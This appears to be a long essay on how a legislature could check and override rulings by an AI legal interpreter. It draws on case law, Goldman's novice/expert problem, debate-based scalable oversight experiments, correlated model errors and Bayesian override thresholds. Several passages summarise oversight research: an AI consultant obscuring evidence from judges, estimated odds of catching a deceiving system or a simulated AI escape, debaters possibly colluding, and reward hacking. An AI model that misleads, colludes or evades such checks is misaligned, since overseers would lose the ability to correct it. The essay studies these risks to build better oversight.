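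The Supreme Court soon barred judges from using Bazelon's approach. The commission that licensed nuclear reactors had adopted a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear waste after a hearing without cross-examination, and Bazelon's court had found the procedure inadequate. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978) the justices unanimously reversed, holding that judges may not demand more procedure than the law requires. Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) reports that they accused the appeals court of "judicial intervention run riot". They also worried that agencies could never know in advance how much procedure a court would want.

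A legislature does not have this problem because it can write the interpreter's procedure into law. For example, it could require the interpreter to publish its sources and answer written questions about any ruling the officer flags.

The waste rule returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas* (1983), this time over its substance. The commission had assumed that long-lived waste would release nothing into the environment after burial. The Court called the reasonableness of this "zero release" assumption the core of the controversy and upheld the rule. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. She also noted that the commission had been open about the uncertainty and had made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere to offset this optimistic one. The case ended more than ten years of rulemaking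 and litigation, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1983).

Eighteen days later the same justices overturned an agency's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The government had required new cars to protect passengers automatically, with either airbags or seat belts that closed by themselves. It then dropped the requirement because manufacturers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that people could detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives. All nine justices agreed that, if detachable belts did not work, the agency should have explained why it did not require airbags instead.

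The justices didn't need engineering expertise to see that a reason for rejecting belts was not a reason for rejecting airbags, but no amount of care would have let them determine whether buried waste will leak over thousands of years. The cases suggest that reviewers should look for gaps in a specialist's argument and be slow to replace the specialist's predictions with their own. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on what statutes mean but left this kind of review in place.

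Courts can defer to an agency on science and still examine its reasoning. Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, describes judicial deference as arguably at its peak on scientific matters. But *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (2015) found that courts reviewing national air quality standards examined the science more rigorously over time, as the agency's methods of analysis improved. The judges could not have set the standards themselves, but they seem to have pushed the agency to explain them better.

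The comparison makes legislators look better equipped than they are in one respect. Judges spend their careers looking for holes in arguments, so they had the advantage there in *State Farm* even though the agency knew more about cars. Legislators have no such advantage, because the interpreter is better than they are at legal argument. Hammond (2024) points out in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* that "expertise" can mean knowledge of a statute, skill in making policy or scientific competence, and that courts often blend them. The interpreter's expertise is in legal argument, which is what reviewing judges are good at.

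### Four tests that need little law

*When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025) lists questions that help decide whether an agency has earned deference, including whether it consulted the relevant experts, whether it had scientific reasons for departing from their advice, and whether anyone can trace how it reached its conclusion. A judge can answer most of these without doing any science, and legislators can ask an AI interpreter similar questions.

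A clerk can check that every case, clause and report the interpreter cited exists, contains the quoted words and is still in force. In the call-records case, suppose the interpreter relied on an old ruling about telegrams. The clerk finds the ruling and confirms the quotation, but the police in the telegram case had read the messages themselves, so the ruling does not settle whether a log of senders and recipients is also private. Noticing this takes careful reading more than legal training. The committee should ask the losing side which sources the interpreter left out.

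Legislators can check whether the interpreter treats like cases alike. Suppose it upheld a law last year that makes banks keep records of every payment for five years. Payments can reveal a visit to a cancer clinic just as calls can, so members may ask why twelve months of call records is too much. The interpreter might reply that the charter mentions correspondence but not payments, and members can weigh that reason. If it gives no reason, or gives one that would also have saved the call-records law, the discrepancy is worth pursuing. Consistency proves less than inconsistency, though, since an interpreter can make the same mistake every time.

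Staff can test the interpreter on this case as the legislature did before relying on it, by giving fresh copies a version with different phone companies, a different governing party or the arguments in another order. If moving the government's lawyers to last lets the law survive in 6 runs out of 20, the result depends partly on who speaks last. Staff should also alter details that ought to matter, for example by cutting the twelve months to one day or limiting the law to people under investigation. An interpreter that strikes down every version may be reacting to the word "surveillance". These runs would reveal arbitrary rulings but not an error that every copy makes.

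The committee asks the losing side for its strongest objection and looks for the interpreter's answer. Here, the government might say that the interpreter could have struck down only the twelve-month period and let phone companies keep records for three months. If the opinion never considers this option, any member can see that it has the same gap as the decision to drop airbags. If the opinion does consider it, members must judge the answer.

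An opinion with a well-hidden flaw could pass all four checks. Suppose the interpreter reads "correspondence" narrowly in paragraph 40, to set aside an inconvenient precedent about envelopes, and broadly in paragraph 112, to cover call records. Every source is real, the result is the same on every run, and the interpreter replies to each objection. Members would need somebody to show them that the two paragraphs use the word differently.

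### When the experts disagree

Suppose the legislature's own lawyer does point to them, and the interpreter replies that the word has the same meaning in both. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studies this kind of situation, asking how a novice can reasonably trust one of two rival experts without becoming an expert. He separates *esoteric* statements, which the novice cannot check, from *exoteric* ones, which the novice can. He then considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and past record.

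Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from how two experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot assess any of the rebuttals. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because coaching can produce them. Both signs are much less useful with an AI interpreter, because it would reply to everything quickly and fluently whether it was right or wrong.

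Bias is easier for outsiders to see. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Members should therefore ask who pays each adviser. The company that supplies the interpreter has a commercial interest in the interpreter's rulings standing, and a government lawyer who defended the call-records law has an interest in its survival.

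Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can check that record because some statements are esoteric only for a time. In 2001, hardly anyone could check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but on the predicted day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. An expert who has often been right about such predictions deserves trust on questions that are still esoteric.

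Later events can test some parts of a ruling. If the interpreter wrote that investigators almost never need records more than three months old, legislators can check that claim against police figures within a year or two. A legislature could keep a register of such forecasts. Later events can't settle what "correspondence" means in a charter, however, so a good record on forecasts is evidence of care and general competence, but only indirect evidence of skill at reading charters.

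Some philosophers doubt that novices can get far with this sort of evidence. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues for giving up the problem as Goldman posed it. This pessimism seems partly right about the two paragraphs. The committee might use the advisers' biases and past records to decide which one to trust in general, but the dispute is about one word, and reading both paragraphs side by side would be more useful than knowing either adviser's credentials. Finding the paragraphs is harder than comparing them.

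### Two AI systems before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a method for finding flaws in such reasoning. In *debate*, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. If one system hides a flaw in step 112 of a 200-step argument, its opponent has an incentive to point it out, and the judge then needs to check only that step. The method relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

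Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a judge questions a single AI system that argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong about half the time. A committee that questions the interpreter about its own ruling is in much the same position as the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human judges in an earlier experiment went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The consultant's answers can also influence which questions the judge asks next.

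In early experiments, whether debate helped depended on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI systems debated questions about a text that the judges could not read. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges got 76%, compared with 48%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested problems in mathematics, code and logic, where the AI judges had all the information. On these problems, debate did not reliably beat judges who answered the question themselves.

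Members reviewing a ruling would be somewhere between these situations. They can read anything the interpreter cites, but they will never read the thousands of cases it chose not to cite. An opponent that has read those cases could point out the two or three that matter.

Experiments with human judges since then have been modestly encouraging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on Covid-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technical subjects that they expected few people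 to know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers also tested AI judges. All the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before a single adviser | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
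| People, Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, Carro and colleagues | 84.9% | 90.4% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 85.3% | 79.0% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, Carro and colleagues | 72.3% | 47.5% | – | – |

People judged more accurately after debates, but not after hearing one adviser. Their starting accuracy was below 50%, worse than guessing, because Carro and colleagues deliberately chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. After debate, they did somewhat better than guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved, the small open model Gemma lost a third of its accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, although that drop might be chance.

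The closest available evidence on how a member would judge a persuasive ruling alone comes from the single-adviser sessions of Rahman and colleagues. Judges rejected the adviser's answer 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood and 16% of the time when it defended the truth. If members reviewed an interpreter's rulings with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, review would do more good than harm only if more than about 30% of the rulings under review were wrong.

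Debate does not improve that break-even point. If judges are right 70% of the time on both right and wrong rulings, they catch 70% of the wrong ones and reject 30% of the right ones, so they again break even when about 30% of the rulings are wrong. With an interpreter that makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 rulings, members who simply voted for the winner of each debate would correct 35 rulings and spoil 285. If good flagging narrowed the debates to 100 rulings, half of them wrong, the same members would correct 35 and spoil 15.

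These are rough conversions from questions about Covid-19 to questions of law. The judges also had no reason to favour either side, whereas members would know that the interpreter is usually right and could require themselves to be much surer before rejecting a ruling. That would help, but not enough. Carro and colleagues found that human judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, and only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

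Members should therefore use a debate to find the disputed paragraph, then check that paragraph by other means. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a similar method, in which two AI systems worked together to reduce their disagreement to a small point that a weaker judge could verify. This raised the judge's accuracy by 12.9% on average. In the call-records case, the two systems might agree that their disagreement depends on whether paragraphs 40 and 112 use "correspondence" in the same sense. A committee can discuss that question with a human lawyer in an afternoon.

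When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question afterwards did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. So committee members should write down their verdicts, and how sure they are, before the chair opens the discussion.

### When the opponent helps

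Debate fails often enough that researchers have studied when it works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested it on programming problems and logic puzzles, where a computer can check the answer. One AI system proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI system judged. The researchers tried five pairings of stronger debaters and weaker judges. In three, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher at telling right solutions from wrong ones than when it heard only the proposer. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

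The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the pairings that failed, judges checked far less when they had a critic, and treated its disagreement as more testimony. Where debate worked, most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. A single independent critique produced nearly all of the gain, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

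*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns training AI systems with feedback from AI judges, found that an extra turn of rebuttal did not help an ordinary judge but brought a deliberately weakened judge's results close to the ordinary judge's. Legislators reading law are closer to the weakened judge, so a reply from the interpreter and an answer to that reply are probably worth the time.

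### A wider gap

None of this shows what happens when the interpreter is far ahead of its judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure it. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess uses. The formula gives the overseer's chance of winning as

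P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_system − E_overseer)/400)),

where E is each player's rating for that game. An overseer 400 points behind would win about one game in eleven. Skill at a particular game can rise faster or slower than general ability, so Engels and colleagues fitted a line for each role in four games.

From those lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of intermediate AI overseers. The estimated success rates were 13.5% for catching a liar in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding malicious code, 9.4% for stopping a simulated AI escape and 51.7% for debate. Debate has the highest rate only because a judge who picks sides at random is right half the time. Members whose verdicts were right 51.7% of the time would be practising uninformed reversal, even if the hearing were fair and orderly.

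More hopefully, the same work found that more capable judges judged debates more accurately, and that more capable debaters were hardly any harder to judge. If that held for law, each improvement in the committee's staff would make its checks more reliable, and improvements in the interpreter would weaken those checks less than one might fear. However, the judges were AI systems answering questions about common misconceptions, and on another set of questions their accuracy barely changed with ability. The estimates also extrapolate from fitted lines and assume that the two debaters really are opponents, although advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

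For people, a bigger gap between debater and judge does not always mean worse judgment. Carro and colleagues' human judges were probably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 than the AI judges were, and they gained the most. The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is neither small nor very large. A debater that knows no more than the judge has little to add, and one that is too far ahead may make points the judge cannot check. Nobody knows where legislators would fall, because nobody has rated them on the scale.

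### Debates about law

Few experiments have used legal questions, and those tested something narrower than a legislature needs. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI systems discuss 264 questions about Japanese statutes. One concerned an adult under guardianship who buys daily necessities without the guardian's consent. The statute lets people cancel most acts of such a person, but not purchases of daily necessities, so the guardian cannot cancel this one.

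Discussion improved accuracy for two of the four models. One rose from 80.9% to 88.5% when the group had to reach agreement, and another from 81.6% to 89.4% when its members voted. The strongest model did no better in discussion than alone, and the weakest fell from 71.9% to 68.5% or lower because its copies confirmed one another's errors. In a separate test on one model, adding participants helped slightly, while adding rounds of discussion lowered accuracy. The participants were all equals, and no weaker judge had to decide who was right.

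Simulated trials have had similarly uneven results. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) reports that a detailed simulation predicted prison terms, probation and fines better than a model working alone, but that simpler simulations did not consistently do so. The paper suggests that too little interaction and unskilled AI lawyers can confuse the judge. In *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), a courtroom-style debate was only negligibly better than the best single-model result at predicting whether young offenders would reoffend, though its performance was more stable.

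In these tests an AI system reached the verdict. Suttle and Lillis showed that AI judges are also open to persuasion, so a legislature that used one to hear the debate would have to check the judge too. Before relying on debates, the legislature should test them with its own members on old cases whose answers lawyers agree on, and compare the members' accuracy with and without the second system.

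### The legislature's own lawyers

Leventhal's scientific aides have a rough counterpart in the lawyers who work for parliaments. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, reports on whether government bills respect human rights. Its legal advisers examine bills, draft questions for ministers and brief the members, who come from several parties and are mostly not specialists.

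Such advisers can see problems that a government prefers not to see. Under a 2005 law, ministers could impose curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects, using evidence that the suspects never saw. In 2007 the committee recommended giving suspects a legal right to be told the gist of the case against them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held in 2009 that a fair hearing required suspects to know enough about the allegations to answer them. Goldman would count this as evidence from the committee's past record.

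The example carries over only in part, because the advisers were predicting the decisions of judges with similar training who reasoned much as they did. An AI interpreter may be better at law than the advisers, and no later court would show which of the two was right. Advisers would be more useful for running the four tests, putting the opinion into plain language, and telling members when a disputed paragraph matters. Ten lawyers could spend about four and a half lawyer-weeks on each of 100 flagged rulings, far more time than any member could spare.

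Despite their title, Britain's parliamentary counsel are government lawyers who draft the government's bills. They know how statutes fit together and would quickly notice if the interpreter had misread the call-records law as covering the content of calls. But they would be assessing a ruling that struck down their own work. The committee can ask them to explain what the law does, but it should have someone else judge whether the ruling is right.

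### A second AI and shared mistakes

A second AI system could read faster than any office of lawyers and might find flaws that they would miss. How much its opinion is worth depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the interpreter. Goldman illustrates the point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The first follower's agreement tells a novice nothing new, and neither does the thousandth's. He puts the reasoning in terms of probability, which for an interpreter and a second system comes to

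odds that the ruling is right, after the second system agrees = odds before × P(it agrees | ruling right) / P(it agrees | ruling wrong).

If the second system is just as likely to agree with a wrong ruling as with a right one, its agreement is no evidence that the ruling is right. Suppose 1 ruling in 100 is wrong and the second system agrees with 90% of right rulings. If it also agrees with 10% of wrong ones, its approval lowers the chance of error to about 1 in 890. If it shares most of the interpreter's blind spots and agrees with 60% of wrong ones, the chance falls only to about 1 in 150.

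Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent experts is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The dispute matters less for AI systems than for human experts, because a legislature can measure how often a second system approves sound and flawed opinions. Its lawyers can plant a known flaw in some sound opinions, mix them with untouched ones and count the approvals of each kind.

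AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A legislature would want both its interpreter and its checker to be among the best available, so the checker could share the interpreter's mistakes.

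Discussion among similar AI systems can lead them to abandon correct answers. In the panels that Carro and colleagues formed from three copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up right answers 25.8% of the time but corrected wrong ones only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the judges in those panels also had different personas, so the mix of models alone may not explain the improvement. *SLMJury* (2026) found no such benefit among small AI judges. Its best discussion reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for the best judge alone, and combining different architectures did not help.

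The committee can make the two systems less likely to share mistakes. Like the system that flags rulings, the second system should come from a different company. It should also decide the case from the parties' papers before it sees the interpreter's opinion, because otherwise it may simply follow that opinion. It should then read the opinion and argue against it. A human lawyer should still review a sample of the rulings on which the two systems agree, since any shared mistakes would be among them.

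### When the checker becomes the authority

If members come to trust the second system, they may do whatever it recommends. A system that no founding text mentions and no voter has heard of would then in effect decide whether the interpreter's rulings stand. The judges that stopped checking when Elasky and colleagues gave them a critic show how easily this could happen. A human adviser could gain the same power, especially one who has served the committee for fifteen years and decides which objections reach it.

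Advisers may also present their own preferences as corrections of error. *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* quotes the law professor Wendy Wagner's argument that agencies have incentives to "cloak policy judgments in the garb of science". An adviser that thought privacy mattered less than catching kidnappers could likewise call the interpreter's balance between the two a misreading.

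The chain of checkers has to end in something that members can see for themselves, because a third checker appointed to watch the second would also need checking. The committee should therefore limit what a checker may submit. It could accept only specific claims, each with directions for testing it, and refuse overall verdicts. "The interpreter uses *correspondence* in two senses, in paragraphs 40 and 112" would qualify, because members can read the paragraphs and put the question to lawyers who disagree with one another. "The interpreter gives too little weight to the needs of investigators" may be a fair criticism, but it leaves the committee to weigh the same considerations itself. Publishing every claim with the interpreter's reply would let outside lawyers catch bad claims.

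## Deciding whether to override

By the end of its checks, the committee has a short list of claims against the ruling, along with the interpreter's replies and the views of a few lawyers. These will seldom settle whether the interpreter made a mistake. Members will usually have to vote without being sure, so they need to know how likely a mistake must be before an override makes sense.

### How sure members need to be

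Members can go wrong in two ways. They can override a right ruling, which has a cost C1, or leave a wrong one in force, which has a cost C2. Let p be the probability that the ruling is wrong. The expected cost of overriding is (1 − p) × C1, because an override does harm only when the ruling was right. The expected cost of letting the ruling stand is p × C2. Overriding is cheaper when

p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1, which is the same as p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

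If leaving a wrong ruling in force is as bad as overriding a right one, members should override when the chance that the ruling is wrong is above 50%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so members should sometimes override a ruling that is probably right. Suppose ten rulings each have a 30% chance of being wrong, and count overriding a right ruling as one unit of harm. Overriding all ten would overturn about seven right rulings, for 7 units of harm. Leaving them in force would keep about three wrong ones, for 3 × 4 = 12 units.

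Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, explains that the law professor John Kaplan proposed this rule for juries in 1968. Doctors use a version of it, described in *The threshold model revisited*, to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In a criminal trial, by contrast, acting wrongly is the worse error. The philosopher Mario Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, considers the old maxim that ten guilty people should escape before one innocent person suffers. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a judge should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

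The simple formula assumes that a correct override does no harm, but even a correct override takes up parliamentary time and leaves people unsure which rulings they can rely on. If k is the harm done by a correct override, the threshold becomes C1 / (C1 + C2 − k). With C1 = 1, C2 = 4 and k = 1, it rises from 20% to 25%. If k is as large as C2, no override is worth making, even if the ruling is certainly wrong.

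### What an objection is worth

Members also need an estimate of p. Suppose a checker, human or AI, objects to 60% of wrong rulings and to 20% of right ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a ruling is wrong once the checker has objected:

P(wrong, given an objection) = (w × H) / (w × H + (1 − w) × F),

where w is the share of rulings that are wrong, H is the checker's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate. If 5% of rulings are wrong, this comes to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.19), or about 14%. That is below the 20% threshold, so the ruling should stand even though the checker objected. If the checker mistakenly objects to only 2% of right rulings, an objection is correct about 61% of the time and members should override.

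The answer changes again as the interpreter improves. The table shows the chance that an objection is correct, for a checker that catches 60% of wrong rulings however good the interpreter is.

| Share of rulings that are wrong | Checker objects to 20% of right rulings | Checker objects to 2% of right rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 61% |
| 2% | 6% | 38% |
| 1% | 3% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 13% |

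The better checker is equally skilled in every row, but members should trust its objections less and less, because almost all the rulings it sees are right. Once fewer than about 8 rulings in 1,000 are wrong, its objections no longer justify an override at the 20% threshold. (The break-even point of 32 in 1,000 for useful reviewers assumed that both mistakes cost the same.)

A rational legislature therefore overrides its interpreter less often as the interpreter gets better. Its members are still doing their job if they look for evidence strong enough to justify an override and would act on it, even if they find none for years. From outside, though, they look just like members who have stopped reading the interpreter's rulings. The low error rate that justifies their restraint is only an estimate, and it may become outdated if nobody keeps looking for mistakes.

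When estimating p, members should use the interpreter's error rate for the kind of legal work in dispute. An interpreter that is wrong in 0.5% of all its rulings may be wrong in 10% of those that depend on ordinary meaning. At that rate, the better checker's objection to such a ruling would be correct about 77% of the time.

Legislators should also consider how the ruling reached them. About 9% of the rulings flagged by the weaker flagger described earlier are wrong. Even the poorer checker's objections to those rulings are correct about 23% of the time, but only if the checker and the flagger make unrelated mistakes.

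A second, independent check can make a doubtful objection more credible. Suppose 0.5% of rulings are wrong and the better checker objects to one, which gives a 13% chance that the ruling is wrong. Members then ask human lawyers, who confirm 60% of real flaws and 10% of mistaken objections. If the lawyers confirm this objection, the chance that the ruling is wrong rises to about 47%.

Members' general suspicion of the interpreter is a poor substitute for a measured error rate. Koppl shows that if the standard of proof is 90%, a jury that starts out thinking guilt 10% likely needs evidence 81 times more probable if the defendant is guilty than if not, while a jury that starts at 50% needs evidence only 9 times more probable. He worries that a low standard combined with a strong prior suspicion would let juries convict on evidence that points towards innocence. A legislature could make the same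 mistake. Members who believed that half of all rulings were wrong would still put the chance of error at 29% after the better checker had examined a ruling and found no error, and at a 20% threshold they would override it.

### Reversible mistakes and catastrophic ones

The threshold depends on the ratio of C1, the harm of a mistaken override, to C2, the harm of leaving a wrong ruling in place. Making either mistake easier to undo therefore changes the threshold. In the call-records case, an override would make phone companies keep storing a year of everyone's call records. If the override lapsed after a year unless the legislature renewed it, a mistaken one might do half as much harm. C1 would then fall from 1 to 0.5 and the threshold from 20% to 11%. If members could revisit the ruling every year, C2 would cover the harm of a wrong ruling for one more year instead of permanently, and the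 threshold would rise.

Neither mistake is fully reversible. Companies can delete the records later, but they can't undo a leak that has exposed who rang a cancer clinic, and the police can't recover records that nobody kept.

A small chance of a disastrous error can justify an override. Suppose the government postpones an election without good cause and the interpreter upholds the postponement. If the ruling is wrong and stands, voters may lose the power to remove the government. If it is right and the legislature overrides it, the election takes place at an awkward time. If the first harm is a hundred times as bad as the second, an override is justified once the chance that the ruling is wrong exceeds about 1%. A serious objection from a reputable lawyer might be enough to raise it that high.

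Now suppose that the interpreter blocks the postponement. Overriding a correct ruling would now be the disastrous mistake, so the threshold for overriding is about 99%. Both rulings concern elections, so the threshold depends less on a ruling's subject than on how it affects the government's power. A legislature should override readily when a ruling gives the government more power over voters or the legislature, and almost never when a ruling reduces that power. A majority will be tempted to do the opposite, particularly if it supports the government.

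With a threshold as low as 1%, the rule can also have the odd result that members should override a whole class of rulings, even without any objection. If 5% of rulings upholding postponements were wrong, one that the better checker had cleared would still have about a 2% chance of being wrong. That is a good reason to write a different default into law, such as requiring the legislature to vote before any postponement takes effect.

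Members could justify almost any override by choosing convenient values for C1 and C2, so they should fix the ratio for each class of ruling before anyone knows which party the next ruling will hurt.

### Why the rule stops at value choices

The formula needs a probability, p, that the ruling is wrong. This makes sense when the interpreter may have overlooked a clause or used one word in two senses, but much less sense when it chose between two defensible readings. If a member understands that twelve months of records would help find some kidnappers and expose many innocent people's habits, and thinks the benefit justifies the exposure, there is no unknown fact for p to measure.

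Members disagree about the values that the formula needs as inputs. C1 depends on how bad it is to store the records, and C2 on how bad it is to lose them. Günther says explicitly that decision theory alone cannot determine which decisions are just. It offers a framework for working out the consequences of a view of justice that someone already holds.

When the question is one of values, legislators should vote for the result they prefer once they understand it, and use probabilities only for the relevant facts.

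Sometimes members are unsure whether a point is a value choice or a point of law. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that it is a value choice, in which case they would prefer an override, and a 30% chance that it is a point of law, on which the interpreter is right 95% of the time. The chance that an override is the right decision is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 72%. If the point were certainly one of law, the chance would be 5%. Because the result depends mostly on whether the point is a value choice, the committee should demand as much evidence for that claim as for an alleged misreading.

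### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

The best evidence on how people use a power to overrule a machine comes from American bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so for 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

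Researchers cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone, so their results helped show how defendants in general would behave if released. The researchers then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did, so that a lenient judge would not look worse merely for releasing more people.

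About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% beat the algorithm and tended to have smaller racial disparities too. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so their success was not just luck.

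Frequent overriding did not distinguish the better judges. Neither did experience, party, a law degree or time as a prosecutor. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Both groups used the information that the algorithm already had in nearly the same way, so the difference apparently lay in how they used what it lacked:

- The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted much.
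- They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors that did predict misconduct.
- The better judges more often set conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker ones more often demanded money.
- When police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over their next four shifts. The better judges hardly changed.

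The last result closely resembles the kidnapping in the sixth week of the call-records dispute. Most of the judges reacted to the event because it was vivid, even though it provided almost no information about the next defendant.

These results are a warning about confident overrides, but they concern predictions about bail, which researchers can check against outcomes in a way they cannot check a constitutional ruling. The algorithm was also a simple points system that did not account for a defendant's mental health or money, so a good judge could consider relevant facts it left out. An AI interpreter would have read every precedent and every argument in the case, so legislators would rarely know anything relevant to a question of law that it did not.

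*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a mathematical model of people taking AI advice, finds that when the human's and the AI's information overlap heavily, combining their judgments is never the best option. In that case, as AI improves, the best arrangement goes straight from people deciding alone to AI deciding alone. Legislators add most where their information differs from the AI's, such as how a ruling works out in a rural constituency, what their voters mean by "correspondence", or what people would give up for privacy. In bail decisions, the better judges were good at picking out information the algorithm lacked and ignoring the rest.

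### Why people and AI together often do worse

The bail study fits a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

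Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better to begin with (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, AI alone detected fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, the same kind of AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, legislators who know much less law than the interpreter are also worse at noticing when it has gone wrong.

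Most of that evidence concerned older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to gather and analyse experiments on generative AI, and found similar results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This favours leaving most legal readings to the interpreter and value choices to members, though the experiments compared also differed in other ways.

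Feedback may also help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that only 10 of the 74 told participants the right answer. When people received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.3), although that estimate is uncertain. Legislators are closer to the first group, because they get a long, persuasive explanation and almost never learn whether their last override was correct. Practising on settled cases would give them some feedback.

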